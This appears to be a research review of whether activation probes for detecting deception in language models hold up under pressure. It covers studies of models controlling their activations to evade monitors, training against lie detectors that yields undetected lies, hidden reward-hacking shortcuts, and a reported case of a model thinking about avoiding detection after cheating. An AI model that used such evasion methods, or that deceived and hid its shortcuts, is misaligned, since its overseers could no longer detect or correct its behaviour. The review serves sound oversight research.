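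Later work both extended this result and cast doubt on it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that an open model with 32 billion parameters could detect earlier injections, but that its success depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt described how a model might access its earlier internal states, the model detected 39.9% of injections, while its false-positive rate rose by only 0.6%. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that Llama 3.1 8B's apparent success at answering yes-or-no questions about injections came entirely from a shift towards answering "yes" to any question. But when the injection was in an early layer, and only then, the model could also pick out which of ten sentences had received it up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A bias towards "yes" can't explain that result.

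Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked what a model has noticed when it reports an injection. In Lindsey's experiment, every trial was either normal or injected, so a model that noticed only that something was odd would score the same as one that noticed the interference itself. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nothing was injected into its activations. Four open models frequently reported these as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two.

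Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviewed a year of work on concept injection and repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models. He describes the results as "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors account for much of what looks like introspection. He doesn't rule out that some models can introspect. The best candidates are proprietary models that only their developers can examine this way, and he argues that those developers now have to show that their models are different.

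Even a definite positive result for injections would be little evidence that a model can detect probes. An injection changes the activations that later layers use, so it leaves a trace that the model could in principle find, while a probe only reads activations and leaves no trace.

A model could still guess what a probe is for. Developers publish papers about deception probes, and a model trained on those papers may have learned that such probes exist and roughly how they work. Anthropic also reports that, in one case, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task and explanations of its activations showed it thinking about how to avoid detection. This is evidence that a model considered a detector without being asked to, though Anthropic doesn't specify which kind of detection the model had in mind.

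A model that knew only that a probe is meant to detect deception would not know any of the probe's thousands of weights. A guess at them might be of limited use, just as an outdated measurement matrix limits a grid attacker.

Two experiments suggest that a model's ability to predict a probe's labels depends more on the probe's subject than on its weights. Ji-An and colleagues had earlier found that models shown sentences with labels calculated from their own activations could predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues repeated this with Llama 3.1 8B, using labels from a probe for moral wrongdoing, and Llama predicted them well. They then shuffled the probe's training labels, so that the probe still read a definite direction in the activations but the direction no longer meant anything. Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would have got by always giving the more common label.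 In the first test, Llama had probably judged the sentences rather than read its own activations.

In the other experiment, *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) showed models a score without telling them what it measured. The design comes from brain research in which volunteers learn to change their own brain activity by watching a circle grow or shrink. Four open models repeated one fixed sentence over 50 turns and, after each turn, saw a score between 0 and 100 that came from a probe. Their task was to raise the score, which they couldn't do by changing the wording. Some sessions rewarded one reading of the probe, some rewarded the opposite, and some gave random scores.

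In the examples that Aoki and colleagues plot, the probe's reading drifted upwards in all three kinds of session, so a rise was no sign of control. What counted was a difference between sessions with opposite rewards. The researchers looked for one at five depths in each model, both in the probe's reading and in the model's own verdict on the sentence. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found a significant difference in 45 of 120:

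| What the probe scored | Comparisons with a significant effect |
|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 24 of 40 |
| Moral acceptability | 13 of 40 |
| Truth or falsehood | 8 of 40 |

All the effects were small, and there were fewest for truth, the subject closest to lie detection. Aoki and colleagues point out that failing this task doesn't prove a model lacks the ability. The score was also noisy, because the probes classified only about 73% of test examples correctly. Still, these models got feedback after every turn, which a model in ordinary use doesn't get from a deception probe. Feedback during training is different, because training can change the model's weights.

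### Changing what the detector reads

Models do much better when they know which concept to control. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for activation control, in which a model copies out an ordinary sentence while trying to control how strongly an unrelated concept, such as bread, appears in its activations. The researchers measure the concept's strength along a direction they calculated separately, so the model knows the concept's name but not the direction.

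The benchmark covers six abilities. Kowalski and colleagues convert each result to a number p, where 0.5 means no control and 1 means full control, and combine the six numbers into a score that runs from 0 to 1:

S = 2(p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆)^(1/6) − 1

The part before the subtraction is twice the geometric mean, which a single weak ability pulls down. These are the values for the model with the highest score and for one of the two with the lowest:

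| Ability | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening the concept | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Pushing it below its ordinary level | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Setting it to graded levels | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Placing it in a chosen part of the sentence | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Strengthening it on every type of word | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Confining it to a chosen layer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Overall score | 0.538 | 0.072 |

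Across 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters, scores ranged from 0.059 to 0.538. No model could confine the concept to a chosen layer to any useful degree. Without this ability, a model that did everything else perfectly would score only 0.78.

Scores didn't rise with model size. Among four Qwen 3.5 models, the two smaller ones (4 billion and 9 billion parameters) scored 0.400 and 0.456, while the two larger ones (122 billion and 397 billion) scored 0.292 and 0.357. Newer models often did worse than older ones in the same family. In Google's Gemma family, scores fell from 0.389 for a Gemma 2 model to 0.351 for Gemma 3 27B, and to 0.249 and 0.175 for two Gemma 4 models.

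The more advanced models' low scores have possible explanations other than weaker control, which would make the models easier to monitor. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that control may have moved into subtler forms that the benchmark doesn't measure. One of their monitors was also poor at detecting the concept in Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS 20B, even when those models were supposed to be thinking about it. A low score may partly reflect researchers' difficulty in reading the model, which would also make it harder to monitor.

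The score also doesn't directly measure how well a model could hide something. Returning a concept to its ordinary level counts as no control, and only going below that level improves the score. But a monitor can't distinguish a concept at its ordinary level from one that is absent.

A model's control over its activations increases during training. Kowalski and colleagues tested versions of two Olmo models saved at different points in training. Scores rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early on to about 0.38 at the end of general training, and to 0.42 and 0.40 after the models had learned to follow instructions. As far as the researchers know, nobody trained any of the 25 models to control its activations, so the ability seems to be a by-product of ordinary training. The researchers did not search for the best prompts, so the scores are a lower limit on what these models can do.

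On simple tasks, this control was enough for models to evade several kinds of activation monitor, though imperfectly. It isn't clear whether monitors in real use would do better or worse. The researchers used standard monitors that weren't trained to resist evasion, which made evasion easier in the experiments. But they also allowed a false-positive rate of 1%, and real deployments often allow much less, which would make evasion easier in deployment.

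Control over bread may not imply control over deception. Kowalski and colleagues chose simple, harmless concepts so that they could compare models, and they note that a concept like deception may be spread more widely through the activations and be harder to control. A model also doesn't need to think about bread to copy a sentence about a bus, so it can turn the concept up or down freely, but a model that is lying has to keep track of the truth to avoid contradicting itself.

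In a related experiment, Gemma 3 27B factored polynomials of increasing difficulty while controlling an unrelated concept in its activations. Its control weakened slightly as the problems got harder, and on the hardest, where it got only 11% right, the effect was no longer clearly above zero. The extra task didn't visibly reduce its accuracy, so at least one model can control part of its activations during demanding work, although here too the work didn't depend on the concept.

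### The missing experiment

These studies examine suspicion, knowledge and control separately. They do not show that models that suspected a test altered their activations as a result. The models that did alter their activations did so because researchers asked them to, and the request was visible in the transcript. None of the studies tests whether a model that suspects monitoring would, without being asked, change its activations to hide its own deception while still carrying it out.

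Researchers could test this with a model organism that has a hidden goal and a deception probe that played no part in its training. They would vary only what the model has reason to believe about being monitored, then compare how often it deceives and how often the probe catches it. If the model deceived just as often when it had reason to believe it was monitored, but the probe caught it less often, that would be the first sign of a model evading its monitor as stealthy attacks evade power-grid state estimators.

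A drop in a probe's score after a model learns that it is monitored would suggest evasion but not prove it. Nguyen and colleagues found that a model's activations change when it believes it is monitored, and that change could lower the score by accident. The researchers would need to give the same information to an honest model and check how far its scores moved. They would also need several probes for unrelated subjects, since a model hiding its deception should lower the deception probe's score more than the others.

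## Which activation monitor designs have held up under pressure

A model that only suspects a probe is running can do little about it. Training is a much stronger pressure because it can change the weights that produce every activation the probe reads. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) reviews earlier work in which models optimised against a probe learned to pass it while continuing the behaviour it was supposed to detect. But training with a detector has also produced honest models.

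### When training with a lie detector produced honesty

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, simulated a developer who can afford to check only some of a model's answers carefully. A lie detector picks out the answers to send to expensive labellers, who always notice deception. The rest go to cheap labellers, who prefer deceptive answers when they don't notice the deception.

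The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, a chief financial officer asks the AI behind an entertainment app whether anything unusual has happened. According to an internal log, the app recommended unsuitable content to underage users. The AI admits this in the truthful answer and denies it in the deceptive one.

The detector was a linear probe that read one layer at the last token of the answer. In the simulated labelling, an undetected lie earned 2 points, a truthful answer earned 1, and a detected lie lost 1, so the best strategy was still to tell lies the detector would miss.

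Cundy and Gleave trained Llama 3.1 8B on these preferences with two algorithms. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. DPO (direct preference optimisation) uses fixed pairs of answers, so the model never tries out its own. These are three of the resulting models, each tested on the same 100 questions:

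| Algorithm | Detector's recall during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of deceptive answers jumped to over 85% once recall fell below about 70% to 75%. With DPO, the share stayed below 25% at realistic levels of recall.

The point values alone would put the turning point much lower. If a model lied without regard to the detector, and the detector caught a share r of its lies, an average lie would earn

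2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r

Lying earns more on average than the 1 point for honesty only if the detector's recall, r, is below one third. At a recall of 57%, the average lie would earn 0.29 points, so lying indiscriminately would have been a bad strategy. GRPO still produced deceptive models because the model learned from its own trial answers which lies scored well. A developer therefore can't judge whether a detector is good enough for training by checking that the average lie earns less than honesty.

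Regularisation also mattered. GRPO maximises

J = R − βD

where R is the reward, D measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets the price of moving. When recall was about 70%, raising β pushed the share of deceptive answers towards zero. When it was about 90%, β made much less difference. Regularisation can help only if the reference model is honest, and Llama had already had some honesty training.

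Cundy and Gleave recommend a recall above 90%, strong regularisation to a trusted model, algorithms that explore less, such as DPO, and a separate monitor that isn't used in training. That recall is hard to reach. At a false-positive rate of 1% in the FIBS agent tests, the EFC probe exceeded 90% recall for only one agent in one of the two collections of tasks. A developer could accept more false alarms in labelling than in deployment, but would have to pay for the extra reviews.

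The turning point probably depends on the dataset, and the researchers used only one. They also aren't sure how model size would affect the result. Probes tend to be more accurate on larger models, but larger models may learn from fewer undetected lies. Developers may also be unwilling to regularise strongly, since they now train reasoning models with ever lower values of β.

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* gives two reasons to expect models to hide from probes less readily than from monitors that read text. A model's abilities depend on its existing representations, so suppressing them tends to make it perform worse. Ordinary training also puts less pressure on activations than on outputs. The FAR.AI team add that their study of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers found surprisingly little optimisation against probes. They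 give no figures, so this is weaker evidence than Cundy and Gleave's experiment.

### Keeping monitors out of training

Many alignment researchers would rather not risk training a model against interpretability tools, the methods for reading a model's internals. Wehner and Fritz note that this practice has become known as "The Most Forbidden Technique". The worry is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a developer trains a model until a probe stops flagging it, the developer can no longer tell from the probe whether the model became honest or learned to pass the probe.

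In one small Google training run, which wasn't part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

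In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The episode isn't evidence about activations, because a model can leave a word out of its reasoning and still take the shortcut, but its activations help to produce it.

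A probe can influence training even when it is left out of the reward. Suppose that a training recipe always produces a deceptive model, and that a probe misses 10% of such models. If the developer retrained from scratch after every alarm, and the attempts were independent, the chance of getting a model past the probe within 20 attempts would be 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). The developer would have selected a model that passed the probe, even though no single model had trained against it. Developers therefore have to keep a monitor meant as a final check out of the choice between training runs too, or at least use it sparingly.

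*Drop the Act* (2026), like Cundy and Gleave, gives some support for allowing limited training with probes. It used a probe to filter reinforcement learning examples in order to reduce theatrical reasoning, in which a model keeps writing out steps after it has settled on an answer. Theatrical reasoning became less common, and the unchanged probe separated it from genuine reasoning with an AUROC of 1.000 before, during and after training. The labels came from making the model answer early, not from the probe, so they would have revealed theatrical reasoning that the probe had stopped detecting. This is good evidence against evasion here, but it comes from one 8-billion-parameter model on one set of programming problems, and a model is under less pressure to hide unnecessary steps than to hide a lie.

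Wehner and Fritz compared two ways of using a probe in training, with toxic language as the target and the small model Gemma 3 1B as the subject. In one, probes ranked the model's answers and DPO trained it to prefer the less toxic ones. Afterwards they tested the probes from training, held-out probes that had played no part in it, and new probes that they trained on the finished model:

| What ranked the answers | Toxic responses (23% before training) | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, new probes |
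|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier that reads text | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Detection was worst after the training that used no probe. A drop in a probe's accuracy after training therefore doesn't prove that the model learned to evade it. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on answers ranked by a probe encourages the model to keep the features the probe reads, since it has to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones.

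The other method put the probe directly into the training objective:

L = L_text + λp(h)

Here L_text measures how badly the model predicts the training text, p(h) is the probability of toxicity that the probe estimates from the activations h, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Training can lower this total by changing the activations without changing the model's words. The probes used in training had an AUROC of 0.942 to 0.958, compared with 0.974 without the penalty, which Wehner and Fritz take as a sign of partial evasion. New probes reached 0.957 to 0.973, so the activations still contained information about toxicity.

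These results are preliminary. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and measured toxicity on only 100 prompts, and the rows in the table differ by at most four toxic responses. The direct penalty barely changed the model's behaviour. After training on toxic comments, 35% of its responses were toxic with the penalty and 38% without it, so the probes weren't under much pressure. Toxicity also shows in the text, so examples for a new probe are easy to label, but successful deception can't be labelled this way.

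### Readings out of the model's reach

We can compare the grid defences with these experiments if we keep tests with an opponent separate from tests without one. An opponent here means anything that pushes towards passing the monitor: training that rewards passing, a user who adapts to the monitor, or a model that researchers have asked to alter its activations. Good accuracy on ordinary examples doesn't show that a monitor holds up under pressure, because a residual test can also be excellent at catching faulty meters and still miss a stealthy attack.

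A model computes all its own activations, so none of them is a protected measurement. However, a developer can run the model's text through a second network, such as a copy saved before training, and read that network's activations instead. The model can then influence the reading only through the words it writes.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a model presents as fact. Probes on Gemma 3 12B flagged doubtful claims, and the model in training chose to keep, retract or correct each one. Other probes scored its choice by reading the activations of the original Gemma, not those of the model in training. The finished system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the model making fewer false claims to begin with. The other 48 came from corrections, including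 their effect on the text that followed. For each correction, the system chose the best of 32 attempts.

This shows that a probe on a frozen copy can usefully guide training, but not that such a probe would catch a model hiding something.

Cundy and Gleave's detector read activations from a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training could not alter that copy, yet it still became deceptive when the detector's recall was low. A frozen copy therefore doesn't give the guarantee that protected meters give on a linear grid. Even when the copy computes its activations faithfully, the text may not contain enough information for the probe to tell a lie from an honest answer.

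Reading a copy could also lose information about how the model reached its answer. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?* They gave four models moral questions with a hint about the user's preferred answer, and trained monitors to predict whether the hint had changed the model's answer. One monitor read activations from the original conversation, while others read activations from altered versions but still had to predict whether the hint had changed the answer in the original.

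| Version the monitor read | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Original conversation | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Same words, different chat formatting | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| Same conversation with an added system prompt | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| Paraphrased conversation | 0.87 to 0.91 |

On this task and another where a tool's output contained planted instructions, access to the original computation raised AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. The gain was notably larger on examples where paraphrasing changed the model's behaviour. These cases may matter out of proportion to their number, because a model whose behaviour depends on exact wording is hard to study from an altered transcript.

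In this experiment, replaying the exact conversation through the same model gave nearly the same results as reading it live, which is convenient for a developer who wants to investigate later. Replay wouldn't protect against a model that computes its lies in a form the monitor can't read, because it would reproduce the same computation. The experiment had no opponent, and all versions ran through the same model, so it doesn't show what a monitor would lose by reading an older copy of the model.

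### Replacing and updating detectors

When a control centre changes its power lines, it can calculate the new measurement matrix and leave the attacker with the old one. Updating a language model does nearly the opposite, because it makes the defender's probe out of date.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this on models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. Duan trained linear probes for four targets, updated the models in 12 ways and ran the old probes on the new activations, for a total of 2,520 comparisons. Quantisation, which stores or processes a model's numbers less precisely to save computing power, cut AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. The damage also depended on the target:

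| What the probe detected | Cases with a large fall in AUROC | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request warranted refusal | 8% | −0.005 | −3 points |
| High-stakes situations | 21% | −0.014 | −12 points |
| Harmful requests | 36% | −0.024 | −10 points |
| Personal information | 57% | −0.089 | −7 points |

The probe for high-stakes situations shows why it is risky to rely on AUROC. Its median fall in AUROC was only 0.014, but its typical loss of recall at a strict threshold was the largest of the four.

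New probes recovered most of the lost performance, so the information had usually moved rather than disappeared. Realigning the updated model's activations with the original's also worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, and it required no labelled examples. Duan concludes that developers should recheck their monitors after any fine-tuning. However, none of the four targets was deception, and none of the updates rewarded the model for passing a probe. Realignment may not help if training has changed which information the activations carry as well as where they carry it.

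Sometimes further training leaves a probe usable but makes its threshold out of date. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) followed models through reinforcement learning that can teach them to bluff on problems whose answers can't be derived. A probe from before this training gave solvable problems scores above its threshold of zero. In ten runs where honesty collapsed, its average score was between 22 and 27 for solvable problems, but had risen to between 2 and 13 for unsolvable ones. The old threshold would therefore misclassify a typical unsolvable problem as solvable, although the probe still ranked the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. A new threshold between the two groups would restore much of the probe's usefulness, but a developer would need fresh examples to set it.

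Cundy and Gleave saw something similar in a model trained against a weak detector. Many of its lies scored below the detector's threshold but well above honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

Replacing a probe is harder when examples of misbehaviour are scarce. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam and to detect dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B. They used 1 to 10 positive examples, with either an equal number of negative examples or hundreds more. For the five best probe designs, the extra negative examples raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 9 points for spam and 3 points for dishonesty.

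They also had a language model write more examples of spam. Doubling the positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse. These results show gains in sample efficiency but don't test whether the probes resist evasion. A handful of examples from an incident might be enough to rebuild a probe for that kind of deception, but they would all come from deception someone had already noticed.

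A developer could in principle keep replacing its probes so that training never had time to adapt the model to any one of them. This would be the closest equivalent of moving target defence, but none of these studies tested it. Wehner and Fritz found that new probes worked well after training, but they did not train the model against a succession of replacements.

### Several detectors at once

The changing pool on the power grid combined ten neural networks. Wehner and Fritz tested a rough equivalent by training a model against ten probes at once. Held-out probes had an AUROC of 0.994 after the model trained against ten probes and 0.938 after it trained against one. Because both figures are high and new probes did about as well as held-out ones, Wehner and Fritz conclude that a pool is largely unnecessary if the developer can retrain.

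That conclusion may not extend to deception, where labels for retraining are harder to get. The ten probes also had little variety, since all were linear and read the same layer. If the model's training made the average activations for toxic and harmless text equal at that layer, no linear probe there could learn to distinguish the two kinds of text, whichever examples it was trained on.

Detectors that use different evidence could have fewer failures in common. Goodfire trained probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task. The probes caught cases that monitors reading the chain of thought had missed. Goodfire derived the activation direction that signals reward hacking from simple synthetic programming examples, and the probes generalised well beyond their training data. Neither result came from a model under pressure to pass the probes.

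If a probe and a text monitor each miss 30% of deceptive answers and their misses are independent, only 9% of deceptive answers pass both. If they miss the same answers, 30% pass, and the second detector adds only false alarms. Ordinary test data can show how much the misses overlap, but only for ordinary cases. A model trained against both detectors would receive its highest rewards for the answers that both missed, so the overlap could grow.

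Separate sources of evidence may also weaken together. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examined five such sources, including behaviour, written reasoning and activations. Drawing on 25 expert interviews and a literature review, they concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers intervene. They made a general forecast and did not test any combination of sources, but the forecast is a reason not to assume that one source will remain reliable when another fails.

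### Reading more layers and tokens

The best evidence that a probe's design can make it harder to evade comes from comparing how probes combine information across tokens. Wehner and Fritz report that Gupta and Jenner (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models against several designs. Standard linear probes were vulnerable, but two other designs resisted: an attention-based probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, and a max-pooling probe, which takes the highest score from any token. The max-pooling result makes sense because a single revealing token can trigger the probe, whereas averaging can dilute that token's score with hundreds of low ones. But taking the maximum also gives honest text more chances to trigger a false alarm, especially when the text is long.

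A monitor that resists one kind of attack may not resist another. Kramár and colleagues' improved designs for Gemini handled long prompts better but did not significantly reduce the success of users who adapted their attacks. These users searched for prompts and couldn't change the model's weights, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that a monitor can hold up when a model is trained to evade it. Robustness to training and robustness to users therefore need separate tests.

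There is even less evidence that reading more layers makes a monitor harder to evade. Oldfield and colleagues' monitors added small trainable components that became active only after the conversation had ended and could draw on the whole conversation across the model's layers. As a check, the researchers inserted a random pattern into one model's activations, with a positive or negative sign that left no trace in the text. The monitors could learn to identify the sign, so they can read information that exists only inside the model. It is unknown whether they would still find such information in a model trained to evade them, and the same is true of the FIBS probes, which read six layers.

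The table compares the grid designs with their nearest equivalents for language models. Two grid designs, adding a secret signal to the controls and randomly changing the system itself, have no equivalent in these experiments.

| Design | Nearest test on a language model | Opponent? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings out of the model's reach | Cundy and Gleave: detector on the original model | Yes, training | Mostly honest with high recall or strong regularisation, otherwise mostly deceptive |
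| New probes after training against old ones | Wehner and Fritz | Yes, training | AUROC of 0.926 or more, for toxicity in one small model |
| Pool of similar probes | Wehner and Fritz: ten linear probes | Yes, training | Held-out AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.938 for one probe |
| Repair after a model update | Duan | No | Realignment worked in all 111 cases that needed it |
| Constant replacement of probes | None | Not tested | – |
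| Unlike detectors together | Goodfire: probes and text monitors | No | Probes caught cases that text monitors missed |
| Wider reading across tokens | Gupta and Jenner | Yes, training | Attention and max-pooling probes resisted, linear probes did not |
| Wider reading across layers | Oldfield and colleagues, Hollinsworth and colleagues | No | High AUROC on ordinary cases |
| Secret signal or random changes to the model | None | Not tested | – |

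The opponent in every "yes" row is a training algorithm. It receives feedback on thousands of answers and can change the weights, advantages a deployed model usually lacks. But it only follows the reward and, unlike a deployed model, can't reason about what a monitor might detect.
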